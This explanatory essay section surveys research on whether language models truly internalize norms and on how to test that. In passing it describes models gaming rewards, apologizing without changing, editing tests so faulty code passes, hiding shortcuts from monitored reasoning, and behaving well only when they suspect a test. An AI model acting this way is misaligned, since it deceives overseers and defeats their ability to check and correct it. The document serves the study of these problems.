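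Work on reward models, which score other models' answers during training, is consistent with Anthropic's results. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training a reward model only to pick the better answer reduced the agreement between its reasons and human reasons by 4% on familiar material and 7% on new material. Without a reward for sound reasons, the model stopped checking the evidence and relied on easier cues that usually led to the same choice. Training it on the reasons too raised agreement by 12% on familiar material but only 1.4% on new material, which is a reason for caution.

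Reasons do not always help. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), a study of training for specific tasks, found that training with explanations improved performance on some difficult tasks but helped less, or distracted the model, on simpler ones. A simple norm such as "write dates with the day first" may therefore not need a justification.

Anthropic's documents suggest that it wants a model that holds values and also accepts limits on acting on them, rather than one that may drop any norm it finds unjustified. Its researchers think direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting around the model's safeguards, but prefer to teach principles for broader ones. The instructions that produced their best examples of resisting temptation told the model to respond to a rule it found unjust by "advocating loudly for the changing of that rule", but to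 leave the final decision to humans. In Morris-Martin and colleagues' framework, an agent can similarly ask for a norm to be changed without changing it alone.

### When stated reasons and test results mislead

A model that gives good reasons for following a norm may still not act on them. Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, and then carry on as before. They recommend measuring what agents do.

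The reasons a model gives are also easy to change. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes training a version of the model LLaMA to break norms, after which 85% of its explanations appealed to self-interest. The version without this training also reached 85% when instructed to reason that way. Instructions could also shift the trained models in either direction.

Many developers look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Training could also make this reasoning less reliable as evidence, for example if a developer penalizes a model whenever it mentions taking a shortcut, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes.

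The developer would intend to enforce a norm against taking shortcuts, but might only teach the model not to write about them. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would then think it was adopting the norm. The factory program with the broken sensor had the same problem, because its license depended on the sensor's reading rather than the air itself.

Observing behavior has its own difficulty, because a model may suspect that researchers are testing it. The most basic test of internalization is whether an agent still follows a norm when it believes nobody is watching. To find out whether a driver stops only because of a camera, a researcher can remove the camera and watch from a window, but this doesn't work if the driver suspects that someone is there. Similarly, a researcher can tell a model that nobody will check its work, but a model that suspects a test has reason to doubt this.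 If it behaves well, it could be because it has internalized the norm or because it suspects it is being watched.

### Which tests carry over?

The table shows how the five tests apply to a norm that an agent stores as text and to one that a model acquired in training.

| Test | Norm stored as text | Norm acquired in training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Carries over | Carries over if the model does not suspect a test |
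| Repeal the norm | Carries over | Clear only if the norm has an issuer |
| Remove the further goal | Carries over if the goal is also stored as text | Usually needs access to the model's internals |
| Let peers defect | Carries over | Carries over |
| Offer a good reason to revise the norm | Carries over, though CRSEC may reject the revision | Carries over within a conversation |

Letting peers defect is the easiest of these tests to run on a trained model, since researchers can control the other agents around it. Adding the secret ballot from Bito and colleagues' experiment would help show why a model goes along with defectors. If it does so only when they can see its vote, it is responding to their opinion of it, but if it also does so in secret, it may have taken their behavior as information.

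Repeal makes sense for a norm such as a company's refund policy, because the company can announce that it has ended. It makes less sense for a model's general honesty, which came from vast amounts of text and many rounds of training. If Anthropic deleted a sentence from the constitution, models it had already trained would stay the same, like the BOID robot whose obligation to keep right did not mention the hospital's rule.

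Removing a further goal is harder still. In Anthropic's dilemmas, the researchers give the model a goal in its instructions and can take it out. But a model may also be honest because honesty pleases users, and researchers can't remove a tendency to please users by editing the instructions. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training, as Anagnou and Salge suggest, can show when such a tendency appeared. To show that the honesty depends on it, researchers would have to find the tendency inside the model, suppress it and check whether the model was still honest.

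It is easy to give a model a reason to revise a norm, but hard to interpret a change in its behavior, because models also change when someone tells them to. A researcher could present a good reason in one conversation and a bad but equally forceful one in another. A model that holds the norm for reasons should revise it only in the first case.

Even then, the revision would usually end with the conversation, since the model's parameters stay the same. This makes it unclear what it would mean for a trained model to abandon a norm. The model can set a norm aside in one conversation and follow it in the next, which looks more like an exception than abandonment. To remove the norm for good, the developer has to train the model again. An agent that keeps notes between conversations is a better candidate for abandoning a norm, because it can record that it has given up the norm and why.

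It is also unclear whether the norm belongs to the model or to a character it plays. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The norm may therefore belong partly to the character that the model usually plays. Researchers could check this by running each of the five tests under several names.
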